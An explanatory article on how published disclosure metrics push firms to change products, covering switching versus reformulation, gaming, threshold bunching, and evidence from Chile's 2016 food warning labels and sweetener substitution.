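# When disclosure metrics make firms change their products to score well

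## How can a label change a product even if few people read it?

Governments regulate many products by requiring firms to publish a simple measure of them. Packaged food lists its sugar and salt content, new cars carry a fuel economy rating, and in the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery. Economists call this quality disclosure. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, define it as a certifying body's effort to measure and report quality systematically for a sizeable share of the products in a market. In the United States, the legal duty to disclose dates back to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and has since spread to loans, factory emissions, airline punctuality and schools. Supporters like disclosure because it leaves buyers free to choose. A restaurant that posts calories can keep selling the same meals, and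 diners who want to lose weight can use the figures.

A disclosure metric is a standard measure of a product or service that firms or officials publish, by law or under a public scheme, so that outsiders can compare products. A legislature or regulator usually decides what to count and what to leave out. American food makers, for example, must report nutrients, but no agency grades taste. Firms often do the measuring themselves. Carmakers test their own cars and send the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whereas local health boards send inspectors into restaurants. The main audience used to be officials who could fine or close a failing business. Newer schemes rely more on buyers, whose choices decide what happens to a firm with a low score.

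### Three ways for a score to improve

After scores are published, the average score of what people buy can improve for different reasons. In consumer switching, people choose different products while the products stay the same, as when a shopper sees a warning and picks another cereal. In reformulation, a firm changes the product itself, such as by putting less sugar in the cereal. Gaming raises the score without a matching gain in the quality that the score is meant to measure.

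A label can change which product shoppers buy only if they read it, but when a firm changes its recipe in response to the label, even shoppers who never read it eat the new recipe. This matters because people often overlook disclosed information. In one study that Dranove and Jin review, published ratings of health plans led just 0.7% of retired federal employees to change plan. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) surveyed a wider body of research in *Disclosure* and concluded that in many cases disclosure has little effect on the people who receive the information but a considerable effect on the firms that provide it.

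A label can change a product that way partly because losing a few customers can cost a firm more than improving the product. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that hospitals with report card scores two standard deviations below expectation stood to lose $1.4 million in revenue a year. Loewenstein and his co-authors suggest that managers may also overestimate how many people are looking, or feel guilty about the figure. They call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. The evidence for it is suggestive at best. Fast-food chains in areas with calorie posting laws added more healthy main dishes than chains elsewhere, but the average calorie content of main dishes changed no differently in the two groups. Loewenstein and his co-authors wonder whether the effect will last once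 firms notice how few customers care.

Some pressure also comes from readers who are not buyers. US rules require employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals, and these rules appear to influence employers more where a union can interpret the information. Sanctions can matter more than publicity. Dranove and Jin report that Hanushek and Raymond compared school results across 42 US states and found that accountability laws raised test scores, while publishing school report cards had no effect.

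Advocates of disclosure cite Los Angeles restaurants more than any other case. The county began posting hygiene grades in 1998, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie attributed most of the fall to cleaner restaurants and to people taking more care in their own kitchens, and little of it to diners choosing cleaner places. The extra care at home involved neither switching nor reformulation, so publicity about a risk can also change behaviour well away from the product with the score.

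### The main forms of gaming

Firms can raise a score without earning it in several ways:

- Ingredient substitution: a firm replaces something the metric counts with something it does not count.
- Tuning to the test: a firm improves the result under test conditions but not in ordinary use, much as a school can drill its pupils for one exam.
- Patient selection: a hospital or surgeon raises a score by choosing whom to treat instead of treating them better.
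- Misreporting: whoever supplies the data supplies false data.
- Leaving the scheme: a firm with a poor score withdraws, and the score disappears from view.

Outright cheating is not rare. Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago's public schools and found severe cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. They found more of it after a 1996 rule held schools accountable for low scores.

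Ingredient substitution is the hardest of these to judge because the product itself changes. French makers of potato chips replaced palm oil with sunflower oil, and *Food reformulation and nutritional quality of food consumption* (Spiteri and Soler, 2017) found that the saturated fat in the chips people bought fell by roughly half. Sunflower oil contains less saturated fat, so the swap improved what health officials wanted to improve. A swap would count as gaming if the new ingredient did as much harm as the old one but the label didn't measure that harm. Economists treat this as a problem of how a firm divides its effort, since it can work on the quality it must report and neglect the rest.

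### Thresholds and bunching

Many schemes convert a continuous quantity into a category using a threshold, a cutoff at which the published result changes. Under Chile's 2016 law on packaged food, for example, the result changes from no warning to a warning. Suppose a cereal must carry a warning if it has more than 22.5 g of sugar per 100 g. A cereal with 23 g can avoid the warning by losing half a gram, while one with 40 g would have to lose 17.5 g. Cutting the second cereal from 40 g to 30 g would do far more for anyone who eats it, but would not remove the warning. A maker also gains nothing under this rule by cutting a cereal from 10 g to 5 g, because it already carries no warning.

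Economists call this kind of step a notch. In fuel economy policy, for example, the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 miles per gallon can bring a large change in tax or subsidy (R&D World). Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment, both under the US tax on cars with low fuel economy and on the mandatory labels.

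Responses like these produce bunching, an unusual cluster of products just on the favourable side of a threshold, often with a gap on the other side. The method of inferring behaviour from such clusters began in tax research (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*) and has since spread to other fields. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* reports large, sharp clusters below tax cutoffs, but many taxpayers stayed just above a cutoff even where a lower income would have left them better off. Such inertia makes the cluster smaller than the incentive alone would produce.

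Products can also cluster at a limit for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chile's strictest sugar limit for liquids is 5 g per 100 ml, which is also the natural sugar content of whole milk, so milk products sat at the limit before the law existed. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) compared the distribution of sugar before and after the law, which distinguishes new clusters from those that already existed. They also found that firms reformulated less in categories whose products started further from the limit. The cost of reformulating matters too. A juice maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener that tastes similar, but sugar gives a cookie its bulk, and the cookie may crumble without it.

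### Splitting the effect

To divide a label's effect between buyers and firms, researchers need to know what people bought and what the products contained, both before and after the label was introduced. They first calculate the average contents of the new purchases using the old recipes. Any difference from the old average must come from people buying different things. They then switch to the new recipes and attribute the rest of the change to reformulation. Barahona and colleagues did this for Chile by computing the sugar and calories in the same shoppers' purchases twice, once with the products' actual contents and once with their 2016 contents.

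Suppose two cereals each have half the market. One has 25 g of sugar per 100 g and the other has 10 g, so the average is 17.5 g. A warning label then applies to cereals above 22.5 g. The maker of the sweeter cereal cuts its sugar to 22 g, and that cereal's market share falls to 45%.

| | Sweeter cereal: sugar, share | Other cereal: sugar, share | Average sugar per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 25 g, 50% | 10 g, 50% | 17.5 g |
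| New purchases, old recipes | 25 g, 45% | 10 g, 55% | 16.75 g |
| New purchases, new recipes | 22 g, 45% | 10 g, 55% | 15.4 g |

The average falls by 2.1 g. Switching explains 0.75 g of that (17.5 minus 16.75) and reformulation explains 1.35 g (16.75 minus 15.4), or 64% of the total. In symbols, if w is a product's market share, s its sugar content, and 0 and 1 mark the dates before and after, then

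change in average = Σ s₀(w₁ − w₀) + Σ w₁(s₁ − s₀)

where the first sum is switching and the second is reformulation.

The split between reformulation and switching depends on the order of the steps. If the researcher changes the recipes first and keeps the old market shares, reformulation explains half of 3 g, or 1.5 g. Switching then explains only 0.6 g, because moving 5% of the market away from a cereal with 22 g saves less sugar than moving it away from one with 25 g. The 0.15 g that moves from switching to reformulation is the cross term, the product of the change in recipe and the change in share. Spiteri and Soler calculate it separately and count it as switching, while the method used for Chile includes it in reformulation. In this example, the choice changes reformulation's share from 64% to 71%, which is enough to matter when comparing percentages across studies.

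Firms also launch and withdraw products, and a new product has no old recipe to compare it with, so Spiteri and Soler add a third component for launches and withdrawals. They find that reformulation lowered the average sugar content of French soft drinks by about 2% between 2010 and 2013, and that launches and withdrawals lowered it by slightly more than 2%. But consumers shifted towards sugarier drinks, which raised it by about 4%, so the net fall was only 0.1%.

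Between 2005 and 2011 the average salt content of household groceries in the UK fell by 5.1%. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2016), in *The importance of product reformulation versus consumer choice in improving diet quality*, found that reformulation accounted for all of the fall, and that consumers switching between products slightly raised salt content. In the 2014 working paper, Griffith and colleagues also reported that a public information campaign over the same period made little difference.

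This calculation does not identify causes. Shoppers may leave a cereal because its price rose or because its new recipe tastes worse, and the calculation counts both as switching, even though reformulation caused the second. Firms may also change recipes for reasons unrelated to any label. Nor does the calculation detect gaming. If a firm replaces sugar with something just as harmful, or simply reports a lower figure, the whole fall in reported sugar counts as reformulation. Finding out whether the product got better requires other evidence about what went into it or what happened to the people who used it.

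### Voluntary schemes

Some of the schemes researchers have studied are voluntary. Before 2016, firms in Sweden, Denmark and Norway could choose to display a Keyhole logo on food, and Britain had voluntary traffic-light labels. In theory, whether disclosure is voluntary should hardly matter because of what economists call unraveling. The best firm publishes its score, the second best publishes to avoid being taken for one of the rest, and so on, until buyers can tell that the firms still silent are the worst. Dranove and Jin report that unraveling often fails to happen. Firms with poor scores stay silent, and many buyers draw no conclusion from that.

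Voluntary labels are a poor guide to the effects of compulsory ones. Products that carry a voluntary label are likely to have been better to begin with, so a simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled products includes differences that existed before the label. A firm with a bad score can also leave a voluntary label off, which the law prevents when the label is compulsory. In Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie found that compulsory grades worked better than voluntary ones. The French and British food results also need caution, because neither study tested a compulsory warning. Several French food companies had signed voluntary agreements with the government to improve their recipes, and Spiteri and Soler think it likely that some of the changes came from those agreements. Their figures are good evidence that firms can change a national diet even when shoppers change little about what they buy,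 but weaker evidence that a label will make firms do so.

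## Did Chile's warning labels change what people bought or what firms sold?

After Chile's warning labels came in, shoppers bought different products and firms changed their recipes. In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warning labels on all processed food that exceeds set limits. Firms cannot opt out, so Chile shows more clearly than the voluntary schemes how a market responds. It is harder to say how much shoppers and firms each contributed, partly because the same law restricted where and how firms could sell and advertise these products.

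### What the law required

Congress first approved the law in 2012 out of concern about obesity, and the details became final in June 2015, a year before the labels became compulsory. A package must carry a black octagon, with words such as "high in sugar", for each limit that the food exceeds. The limits cover sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat, and they became stricter in 2018 and 2019.

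| Limit per 100 g or 100 ml | Solids 2016 | Solids 2018 | Solids 2019 | Liquids 2016 | Liquids 2018 | Liquids 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar (g) | 22.5 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Calories (kcal) | 350 | 300 | 275 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Sodium (mg) | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Saturated fat (g) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The government announced all three stages at the outset, so a firm choosing a new recipe in 2016 already knew the limits for 2019. Legislators considered separate limits for each type of food but rejected the idea because shoppers might have thought an unlabelled cookie was healthy in absolute terms. Foods with no added sugar, sodium or saturated fat are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

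Schools also may not sell or promote a product that carries an octagon, and firms may not advertise it to children under 14. From mid-2018 the law also banned television advertising of these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., regardless of audience. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, cite a 63% drop in television advertisements for such products during that second phase. A firm that reduces a product's sugar to just below the limit can therefore remove the octagon, sell the product in schools and advertise it to children again, so it would have a reason to reformulate even if no shopper looked at the label.

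### What shoppers bought

Walmart accounts for more than 40% of supermarket sales in Chile. Barahona and colleagues obtained its records of every food purchase between May 2015 and March 2018, and followed about 524,000 regular customers through its loyalty programme. After the law, the sugar these customers bought fell from 27.3 g to 24.9 g per dollar spent, or 9%, and calories fell from 488 to 457 per dollar, or 6%. Both falls lasted until the end of the data, and the results look similar per kilogram or litre of food.

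Sugar and calories in purchases also fell when Barahona and colleagues held every recipe at its 2016 contents, so part of the change came from consumers switching products. The drop was larger with the actual recipes because firms had reformulated. Barahona and colleagues plot both series but give no figures for the gap between them, so their results show that both responses mattered but not how much each contributed. They also had recipes for only two dates, early 2016 and 2018, and assumed that every recipe changed in June 2016. The sudden drop from reformulation in their graph is partly a result of that assumption.

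Shoppers hardly switched between types of food. Cereal made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law, although 62% of cereals carried a warning and no eggs did. Across 69 food categories, revenue in a category where every product had a warning fell by about 3% relative to one where none did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Shoppers switched products within some categories. Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to cereals without one. The relative fall was about 10% for soft drinks and ice cream, with no clear change for burgers or checkout candy. If everyone who gives up a labelled product buys an unlabelled one instead, a 10% relative fall means roughly 5% fewer sales of labelled products and 5% more of unlabelled ones.

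This pattern restricts how much a single set of thresholds can do. In categories that made up 59% of spending, either almost all products carried warnings or almost none did. A warning doesn't help someone choose between two chocolate bars if both carry one, and few people respond by buying fruit instead.

Shoppers responded more when the warning told them something new. Barahona and colleagues asked people to estimate what was in different products. For sugar in soft drinks, the correlation between the average estimate and the true content was 0.94, since most people know which drinks are diet drinks. For calories in cereal, it was 0.23. Shoppers may also have responded more to the labels on cereal because cereals cover a continuous range of sugar content, which makes a slightly less sugary one easy to find, whereas most soft drinks have either a lot of sugar or none.

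### Which cereals lost buyers

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, used the same Walmart records to study the cereal market. They covered 94 cereals from 14 firms, which together made up 94% of cereal revenue. In August 2019 they also surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, where packages did not yet carry warnings, to find out what shoppers believe about cereals when they see no warnings.

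They then divided the labelled cereals into two groups by those beliefs. Cereals that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded within six months. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled cereals, and the loss persisted. The cereals with the most calories lost about as much as the other labelled cereals. They should have lost the most if the warnings had worked by reminding people that calories matter, rather than informing them about particular products.

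Cereal makers also changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, and eight of those were bunched at the limit. Nine of the 27 regulated cereals above the sugar limit moved below it. Barahona and colleagues calculated the average content of all cereals using each product's sales before the law, to exclude the effect of shoppers switching products. On that measure, reformulation cut sugar by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%.

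The evidence on prices is less settled. Barahona and colleagues found that the price of labelled cereals fell by 5.5% relative to unlabelled ones, or 4.2% when they compared identical packages. Makers may have charged more for unlabelled cereals because more people wanted them and because new recipes cost more. Pachali and co-authors had concluded that the warnings made labelled cereals more expensive, but they studied only 14 cereals, three of which had no warning. When Barahona and colleagues limited their data to those 14, they found no significant difference in price changes. Their later study of 17 categories also found very limited price effects, so prices probably explain little of the overall fall in sugar.

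### Simulating the firms' response

A comparison of purchases before and after the law cannot show what would have happened if firms had not reacted. To estimate that, Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market. Each shopper in the model chooses the cereal with the highest expected value:

expected value = taste − α × price − φ × expected sugar and calories

Here α is how much the shopper minds paying and φ is how much they mind the damage to their health. Shoppers cannot see the true contents, so they rely on their beliefs, which they update when they see a warning or notice that there isn't one. Suppose a cereal carries a calorie warning, which means it has more than 350 kcal per 100 g. A shopper who had guessed 300 has to revise the guess a lot, while one who had guessed 400 learns almost nothing.

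On the firms' side, each cereal has a recipe that produces its taste at the lowest cost. Moving away from that recipe costs more the further the firm goes:

cost per 100 g = lowest cost + λ × (sugar − sugar in cheapest recipe)²

In the model, the cost of removing sugar rises with the square of the amount removed, so removing 8 g costs four times as much as removing 4 g. A firm pays this cost only if the extra sales from avoiding the warning are worth more. The estimated extra cost averages 2.8 cents per 100 g for products that bunched at a limit, or 4.4% of the average price.

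Barahona and colleagues then ran three simulations and compared each with a market without the law. Their measure of consumer welfare counts the true health damage from what people eat, along with taste and price.

1. Warnings appear, but firms change nothing. Sugar intake from cereal falls by 6.8% and calories by 0.6%. Shoppers gain the equivalent of $0.27 a year each, or 1.1% of what they spend on cereal. They eat more healthily and spend less, but many end up with cereals they find less tasty, such as oatmeal.
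2. Firms can also change their prices. They raise the price of unlabelled cereals and lower the price of labelled ones, and the gain falls slightly to $0.25.
3. Firms can change both prices and recipes. The tastier cereals become healthier but more expensive, and the gain rises to $0.46. That is 70% more than in the first simulation.

The gain is small in dollars because the average customer spent about $25 a year on cereal. It is 8% of what shoppers would gain if they knew exactly what every cereal contained.

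Almost all of the extra benefit in the third simulation comes from calories. The contribution from sugar is negative, even though firms cut the sugar in their products. More cereals now avoid the warning, and the newly unlabelled ones are sweeter than those that were already unlabelled, so the average sugar content of unlabelled cereals rises. A shopper who treats the lack of an octagon as a sign of a healthy product can then eat more sugar. Barahona and colleagues assume that shoppers do not realise that many products sit just under the limit, as people in Chile told them in interviews.

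The results also depend on the model's assumption that new recipes taste the same as old ones. Managers at the two largest cereal makers said that keeping the taste the same was their explicit goal. The model also treats the ingredients that replace sugar as harmless. If they are not, the 70% figure is too high.

### Why counting firms' responses favours a stricter limit

If firms never changed their recipes, the best limit would be the one that gives shoppers the most information. A limit that is too high puts a warning on almost no cereals and one that is too low puts a warning on almost all of them, so neither helps people tell cereals apart. In a simplified version of the model where shoppers misjudge only sugar, Barahona and colleagues found that the most useful limit was 16.5 g of sugar per 100 g.

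When firms can reformulate, the limit also gives them a target. If a cereal is cheapest to make with 20 g of sugar, its maker has no reason to change it under the 2016 limit of 22.5 g. With a limit of 16.5 g, the maker can avoid the warning by removing 3.5 g. With a limit of 8.5 g, it would have to remove 11.5 g, which costs almost 11 times as much under the squared formula. Fewer makers will reformulate to meet the stricter limit, but each one that does will remove far more sugar. Barahona and colleagues found that these two effects balance at 8.5 g. Compared with a limit of 16.5 g, that limit cuts sugar intake by a further 38% and increases the welfare gain by 20%.

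Chile's final limit of 10 g is close to the model's figure of 8.5 g. But the model is based on purchases and recipes observed while the limit was 22.5 g, so its prediction for 8.5 g relies heavily on the assumed shape of the cost curve. Later data also give some reason for caution. Barahona and colleagues checked recipes again in 2021, after the strictest limits had taken effect, and found that solid foods had changed only modestly, with much of the change coming from yogurt.

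They also compared the label with a tax on each gram of sugar. The best tax in the model, about 0.3 cents per gram, cut sugar by 31% more than the best label did. A tax gives firms a reason to remove sugar from every product, including those far above the limit. But shoppers also pay the tax, so the welfare gain was 29.5% smaller than with the label. The tax produces the larger welfare gain if people have other reasons for eating too much sugar, such as poor self-control, or if the government can put the revenue to very good use.

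### Evidence from other data

In *Beyond Consumer Switching* (2022), Jorge Alé-Chilet and Sarah Moshary studied the same cereal market with monthly sales data from the research company Nielsen, so their results do not depend on Walmart's customers. They also found cereals bunched just below the limits. According to Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, an article on their research, the share of cereals below the calorie limit rose from about 13% to 28%. The cereal people bought had 4% fewer calories, or about 17 kcal less per 100 g, and 1.5 g less sugar. Slightly more than half of the fall in calories came from reformulation, and the rest came from people switching cereals.

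The two cereal studies agree closely on reformulation. Alé-Chilet and Moshary attribute slightly more than half of a 17 kcal reduction to it, which is about 9 or 10 kcal, and Barahona and colleagues estimate 10.8 kcal. The studies disagree on consumer switching. In Barahona and colleagues' simulation without any response from firms, switching cut calories by only 0.6%. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the simulation isolates the effect of the warnings, while Alé-Chilet and Moshary compared purchases before and after the whole law took effect.

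Alé-Chilet and Moshary also explain how making a product healthier can worsen some people's diets. Suppose the maker of Froot Loops cuts the cereal's sugar from 12 g to 9 g per serving. Someone who switches to it from Frosted Flakes, with 10 g, eats less sugar, but someone who switches from Cheerios, which the researchers count as having none, eats more. They found that reformulation lowered calories on balance.

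Taillie and colleagues looked at a wider range of food over a longer period. They used purchase records from 2,844 urban households in Kantar's market research panel from July 2013 to June 2019, which includes the first year of the stricter 2018 limits. They compared these purchases with a projection of the trend from the three years before the law. Under the 2018 limits, each person was buying 20.2% less sugar and 8.3% fewer calories (about 36 kcal a day) than projected. Poorer and richer households cut their calories by similar amounts.

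| Study | Food covered | Measure | Sugar | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barahona and colleagues | All food at Walmart, to March 2018 | Per dollar, before and after | −9% | −6% |
| Barahona and colleagues | Cereal at Walmart | New recipes only | −11.5% | −2.8% |
| Alé-Chilet and Moshary | Cereal | Per 100 g bought | −1.5 g | −4% |
| Taillie and colleagues | Packaged food and drink, 2016 to 2018 | Per person, against projected trend | −17.6% | −8.8% |
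| Taillie and colleagues | Packaged food and drink, 2018 to 2019 | Per person, against projected trend | −20.2% | −8.3% |

For the first phase, Taillie and colleagues estimate a fall in sugar almost twice as large as the one at Walmart, though one figure is per person and the other per dollar. Their estimates also depend heavily on how they project the trend from before the law. When they used only the last 18 months before the law, the fall in calories from food shrank or reversed and was no longer statistically significant. The fall for drinks became smaller but remained significant.

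Sugar purchased from products "high in" one of the four measures fell by 36.8%, but that figure reflects reformulation as well as switching. Taillie and colleagues applied the 2019 limits to every year, so a drink that a firm reformulated in 2017 moves out of the "high in" group even if the same people keep buying it. This is partly why sugar from products below the limits rose by 35.4%. Total sugar from all products is a better guide. Most of its fall came from drinks, while sugar purchased from solid food hardly changed.

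The second phase's stricter limits and daytime advertising ban do not seem to have cut total calories much further. The estimated reduction was 40 kcal per person per day in the first phase and 36 in the second. Taillie and colleagues noticed that the first phase began with a sudden drop, while the second showed a more gradual decline. They suggest that the sudden drop came mostly from new recipes and the gradual decline possibly from changing habits. But they updated the recipes in their data only about once a year, so any reformulation would look sudden.

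### How much of the change came from the label?

The full law applied to the whole country, so no study of it has a group of unaffected Chilean shoppers for comparison. Shoppers often replace labelled products with unlabelled ones, so the law affects purchases of both, and comparing the two does not solve the problem. Other changes over the same years, such as rising education levels among the households in the Kantar panel, could also explain part of the fall.

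Araya and co-authors, whose work Barahona and colleagues describe, separated the effect of the labels from that of the advertising and school rules. Those rules did not yet apply when packages with warnings began reaching stores at different times, so any difference between stores should come from the labels. Sales of labelled cereals fell, but sales of chocolate and cookies did not. This is the clearest evidence that the labels themselves changed what people bought, although it covers only the very short run and a few products.

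Barahona and colleagues instead tested the role of advertising by adding the number of television advertisements for each cereal to their model, which barely changed the results. Cereal appeared in only 0.5% of all television advertisements before the law, so it had little television advertising to lose. This check does not cover school sales or marketing outside television, and it provides little evidence about products that advertise more heavily.

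Relying on one retailer is a smaller concern. Walmart's regular customers are broadly similar to Chile's urban population, although richer households are somewhat overrepresented. Walmart's records would miss any customers who started buying sweets elsewhere, but the Nielsen and Kantar data also show falls, and Kantar's households recorded purchases from different retailers.

The survey in Argentina is a weaker part of the evidence. Barahona and colleagues surveyed Argentines because Chileans had already lived with the warnings for three years, and Argentina had a similar population and food market. In pilots, people's estimates of calories and sugar changed with the reference products they saw, but the ranking of products and the distances between them stayed stable. The researchers therefore used only the relative differences and let the model estimate the overall level. An error in that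 level would affect the simulations, but the finding about the 40% fall depends only on Argentines and Chileans having similar ideas about which cereals are high in calories.

### Obesity and health

Chile passed the law to reduce obesity, but these studies measure purchases and do not track people's weight or health. Household grocery records also miss much of what people eat in restaurants and at school. Taillie and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found improvements in children's diets after the first phase, and diet is a closer measure of the law's goal than purchases are. They say future research still needs to establish whether the changes in purchases improved people's diet quality and health.

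The effects of the final limits are harder to measure because of their timing. The limits took effect in June 2019, mass protests began that October, and the pandemic reached Chile early in 2020. Taillie and colleagues left this third phase out of their study because these events disrupted the food supply and people's shopping. Lockdowns could also have affected weight directly, so simply comparing obesity rates before and after the final limits would not isolate the law's effect.

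## Was the reformulated food healthier?

The contents of packaged food are easier to check than its effect on body weight, which depends on many other things. Chilean manufacturers must print the amount of each nutrient per 100 g or 100 ml on the package, along with the type and amount of any sweetener. Researchers have photographed these packages in Santiago's supermarkets since before the warnings began. Because manufacturers supply the figures, these studies measure declared contents.

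### Sugar, salt and calories in Chile's best-selling foods

*Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025) compared packages from before the law with packages from early 2017, 2019 and 2020. Each later round came seven or eight months after new limits took effect. The study included products with at least 1% of the sales in their food group, between 2,400 and 3,900 products per period. It applied the final 2019 limits to every year, so a change in the results reflects a change in the food rather than in the rule.

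Before the law, 70.8% of these products exceeded at least one of the final limits. The share fell to 63.4% in 2017, 54.5% in 2019 and 52.5% in 2020. Most of the improvement came from sugar and sodium.

| Share of products over the final limit | Solids, before | Solids, 2020 | Liquids, before | Liquids, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any limit | 80.5% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 26.1% |
| Sugar | 34.3% | 29.9% | 33.4% | 11.7% |
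| Sodium | 41.9% | 28.6% | 17.8% | 12.6% |
| Saturated fat | 38.1% | 33.1% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Calories | 46.1% | 46.6% | 14.4% | 5.7% |

Calories in solid foods did not fall, partly because candies rose from 14% of these foods before the law to 20% in 2020. Even without candies, the share of solid foods over the calorie limit fell only slightly, from about 39% to 37%.

Breakfast cereals suggest a better explanation, which is that makers replaced most of the sugar with starch or other ingredients that also contain calories. The median cereal had 22 g of sugar per 100 g before the law and 9.5 g in 2020. Removing 12.5 g of sugar takes out about 50 kcal, but the median cereal's calories fell by only 13 kcal, from 386 to 373. The comparison is rough because the two medians describe different sets of cereals. In a drink, water can replace the sugar.

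Rebolledo and colleagues could not tell whether a food group improved because makers changed recipes or because they launched and dropped products. Two other studies suggest that recipe changes accounted for much of the improvement. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, followed 1,915 individual products through the first phase and found results similar to those for the whole market. Barahona and colleagues found little sign that the labels changed which products entered or left the market.

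The best-selling products also improved more than the rest. When Rebolledo and colleagues included less popular products, the changes in solid foods were smaller. Many of those products come from abroad, and foreign makers have little reason to change a recipe for a market as small as Chile. Small Chilean firms also had three extra years to comply.

### Bunching by type of food

The averages hide large differences between foods. Barahona and colleagues looked at 13 categories in which some products exceeded the sugar limit and could plausibly get below it. Weighted by sales, nearly all the yogurts over the limit in 2016 had moved below it by 2018, but fewer than 10% of the cookies had. Milk, desserts and juice were closer to yogurt, while soft drinks, cereal and ice cream were closer to cookies.

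Cost explains much of why some products were reformulated and others weren't, since cheap sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt and juice but not in cookies. How far a product is from the limit also matters. In 2020 a quarter of cakes and cookies still had more than 37 g of sugar per 100 g, and a quarter of candies had more than 65 g, against a limit of 10 g. A maker also gains more by avoiding a warning when the warning would drive away many customers. Coca-Cola cut the sugar in regular Fanta and Sprite in September 2017 to remove their octagonal warning labels, but some other soft drinks kept their recipes. Barahona and colleagues think this is because many of them already had a sugar-free version for customers who minded the warning.

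Yogurt also shows that the pressure to reformulate depends on how a rule classifies a product. Chile sets different limits for food sold by weight and food sold by volume, and yogurt is sold both ways. In 2016 the sugar limit was 6 g for yogurt sold by volume and 22.5 g for yogurt sold by weight. When Reyes and colleagues treated every yogurt as a solid, none exceeded the 22.5 g limit. Makers of yogurt sold by weight therefore had no reason to cut sugar until the limit fell close to what their products contained. In early 2019, 23% of best-selling yogurts were still over their final limit, and a year later none were.

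Products in several categories changed again as the limits tightened. The table compares typical contents in the survey by Rebolledo and colleagues with the limits in force at the time.

| Per 100 g or 100 ml | Before | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sugar limit, solids* | none | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Breakfast cereal, median sugar | 22 g | 19 g | 14 g | 9.5 g |
| Candy, median sugar | 55 g | 54 g | 54 g | 55 g |
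| *Sugar limit, liquids* | none | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Drinks, upper quartile of sugar | 8 g | 5.6 g | 4.8 g | 4.8 g |
| *Sodium limit, solids* | none | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| Savoury baked goods, upper quartile of sodium | 581 mg | 591 mg | 399 mg | 394 mg |
| Sausages, median sodium | 899 mg | 789 mg | 790 mg | 790 mg |

Makers of cereals and drinks reformulated their products to meet each successive limit. Makers of crackers and similar savoury baked goods had cut sodium to 399 mg by early 2019, some months before the 400 mg limit took effect. They could do this because the government had announced all three stages early. Sausage makers cut sodium to just under the first limit and then stopped, so by 2019 a sausage with 790 mg carried the warning again. It still had less sodium than the typical sausage before the law.

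The sweetest cereals may have lost sugar and then regained it. Before the law, a quarter of cereals had at least 30 g of sugar per 100 g. This upper quartile fell to 22 g in 2017, just under the limit at the time, then rose to 24 g in 2019 and 29.9 g in 2020. Once the limit had dropped to 10 g, cereals with 22 g and 30 g carried the same warning, so some makers may have put the sugar back. However, the samples contain different cereals each year, which could also produce this pattern.

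Few drink recipes changed, but the changes affected popular products. *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026) followed about 3,500 drinks that Chilean households bought, and counted a recipe as changed if its sugar content moved by more than 20%. Among high-sugar drinks that stayed on sale through the first phase, 14% cut their sugar and 26% raised it. Even so, the sugar each person bought in drinks fell by 3.9 g a day, and new recipes accounted for 1.1 g of that. In the second phase it fell by a further 2 g, of which reformulation contributed only 0.3 g. The liquid sugar limit fell only from 6 g to 5 g in that phase, so drinks already below 5 g did not need to change again.

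### Sweeteners in place of sugar

Chile's octagonal warning labels cover sugar but not intense sweeteners such as sucralose, aspartame and stevia, which can replace it with few or no calories. A manufacturer can therefore keep a drink just as sweet and lose the warning. This is the clearest case of ingredient substitution in Chile.

*Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners* (Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues, 2021) compared the ingredient lists of 999 sweet products sold both before the law and in early 2017. The share containing at least one non-nutritive sweetener rose from 37.9% to 43.6%. It rose from 72% to 82.6% in drinks, from 50% to 66.7% in milk drinks and from 13.9% to 22.7% in desserts and ice cream. It did not change in breakfast cereals, where these sweeteners cannot supply the bulk that sugar does.

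Of the products that had dropped below the sugar limit, 34.4% had gained a sweetener, compared with 2.8% of those whose sugar status had not changed. The gap is strong evidence that makers used sweeteners to escape the warning. The 34.4% may understate how often they did so, because it counts only products that had no sweetener before. A maker could replace sugar with more sucralose in a drink that already contained some, and the figure would not rise. However, the figure covers only the first phase, and makers can also cut sugar without adding a sweetener, by making a product less sweet.

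Sweeteners did not usually replace sugar completely. More than 70% of the products with a sweetener also contained an ingredient that adds sugar. By 2019 sweeteners had become hard to avoid in some foods. *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* describes a survey of 1,489 Chilean products. More than half contained a sweetener, including 98.3% of the flavoured milks.

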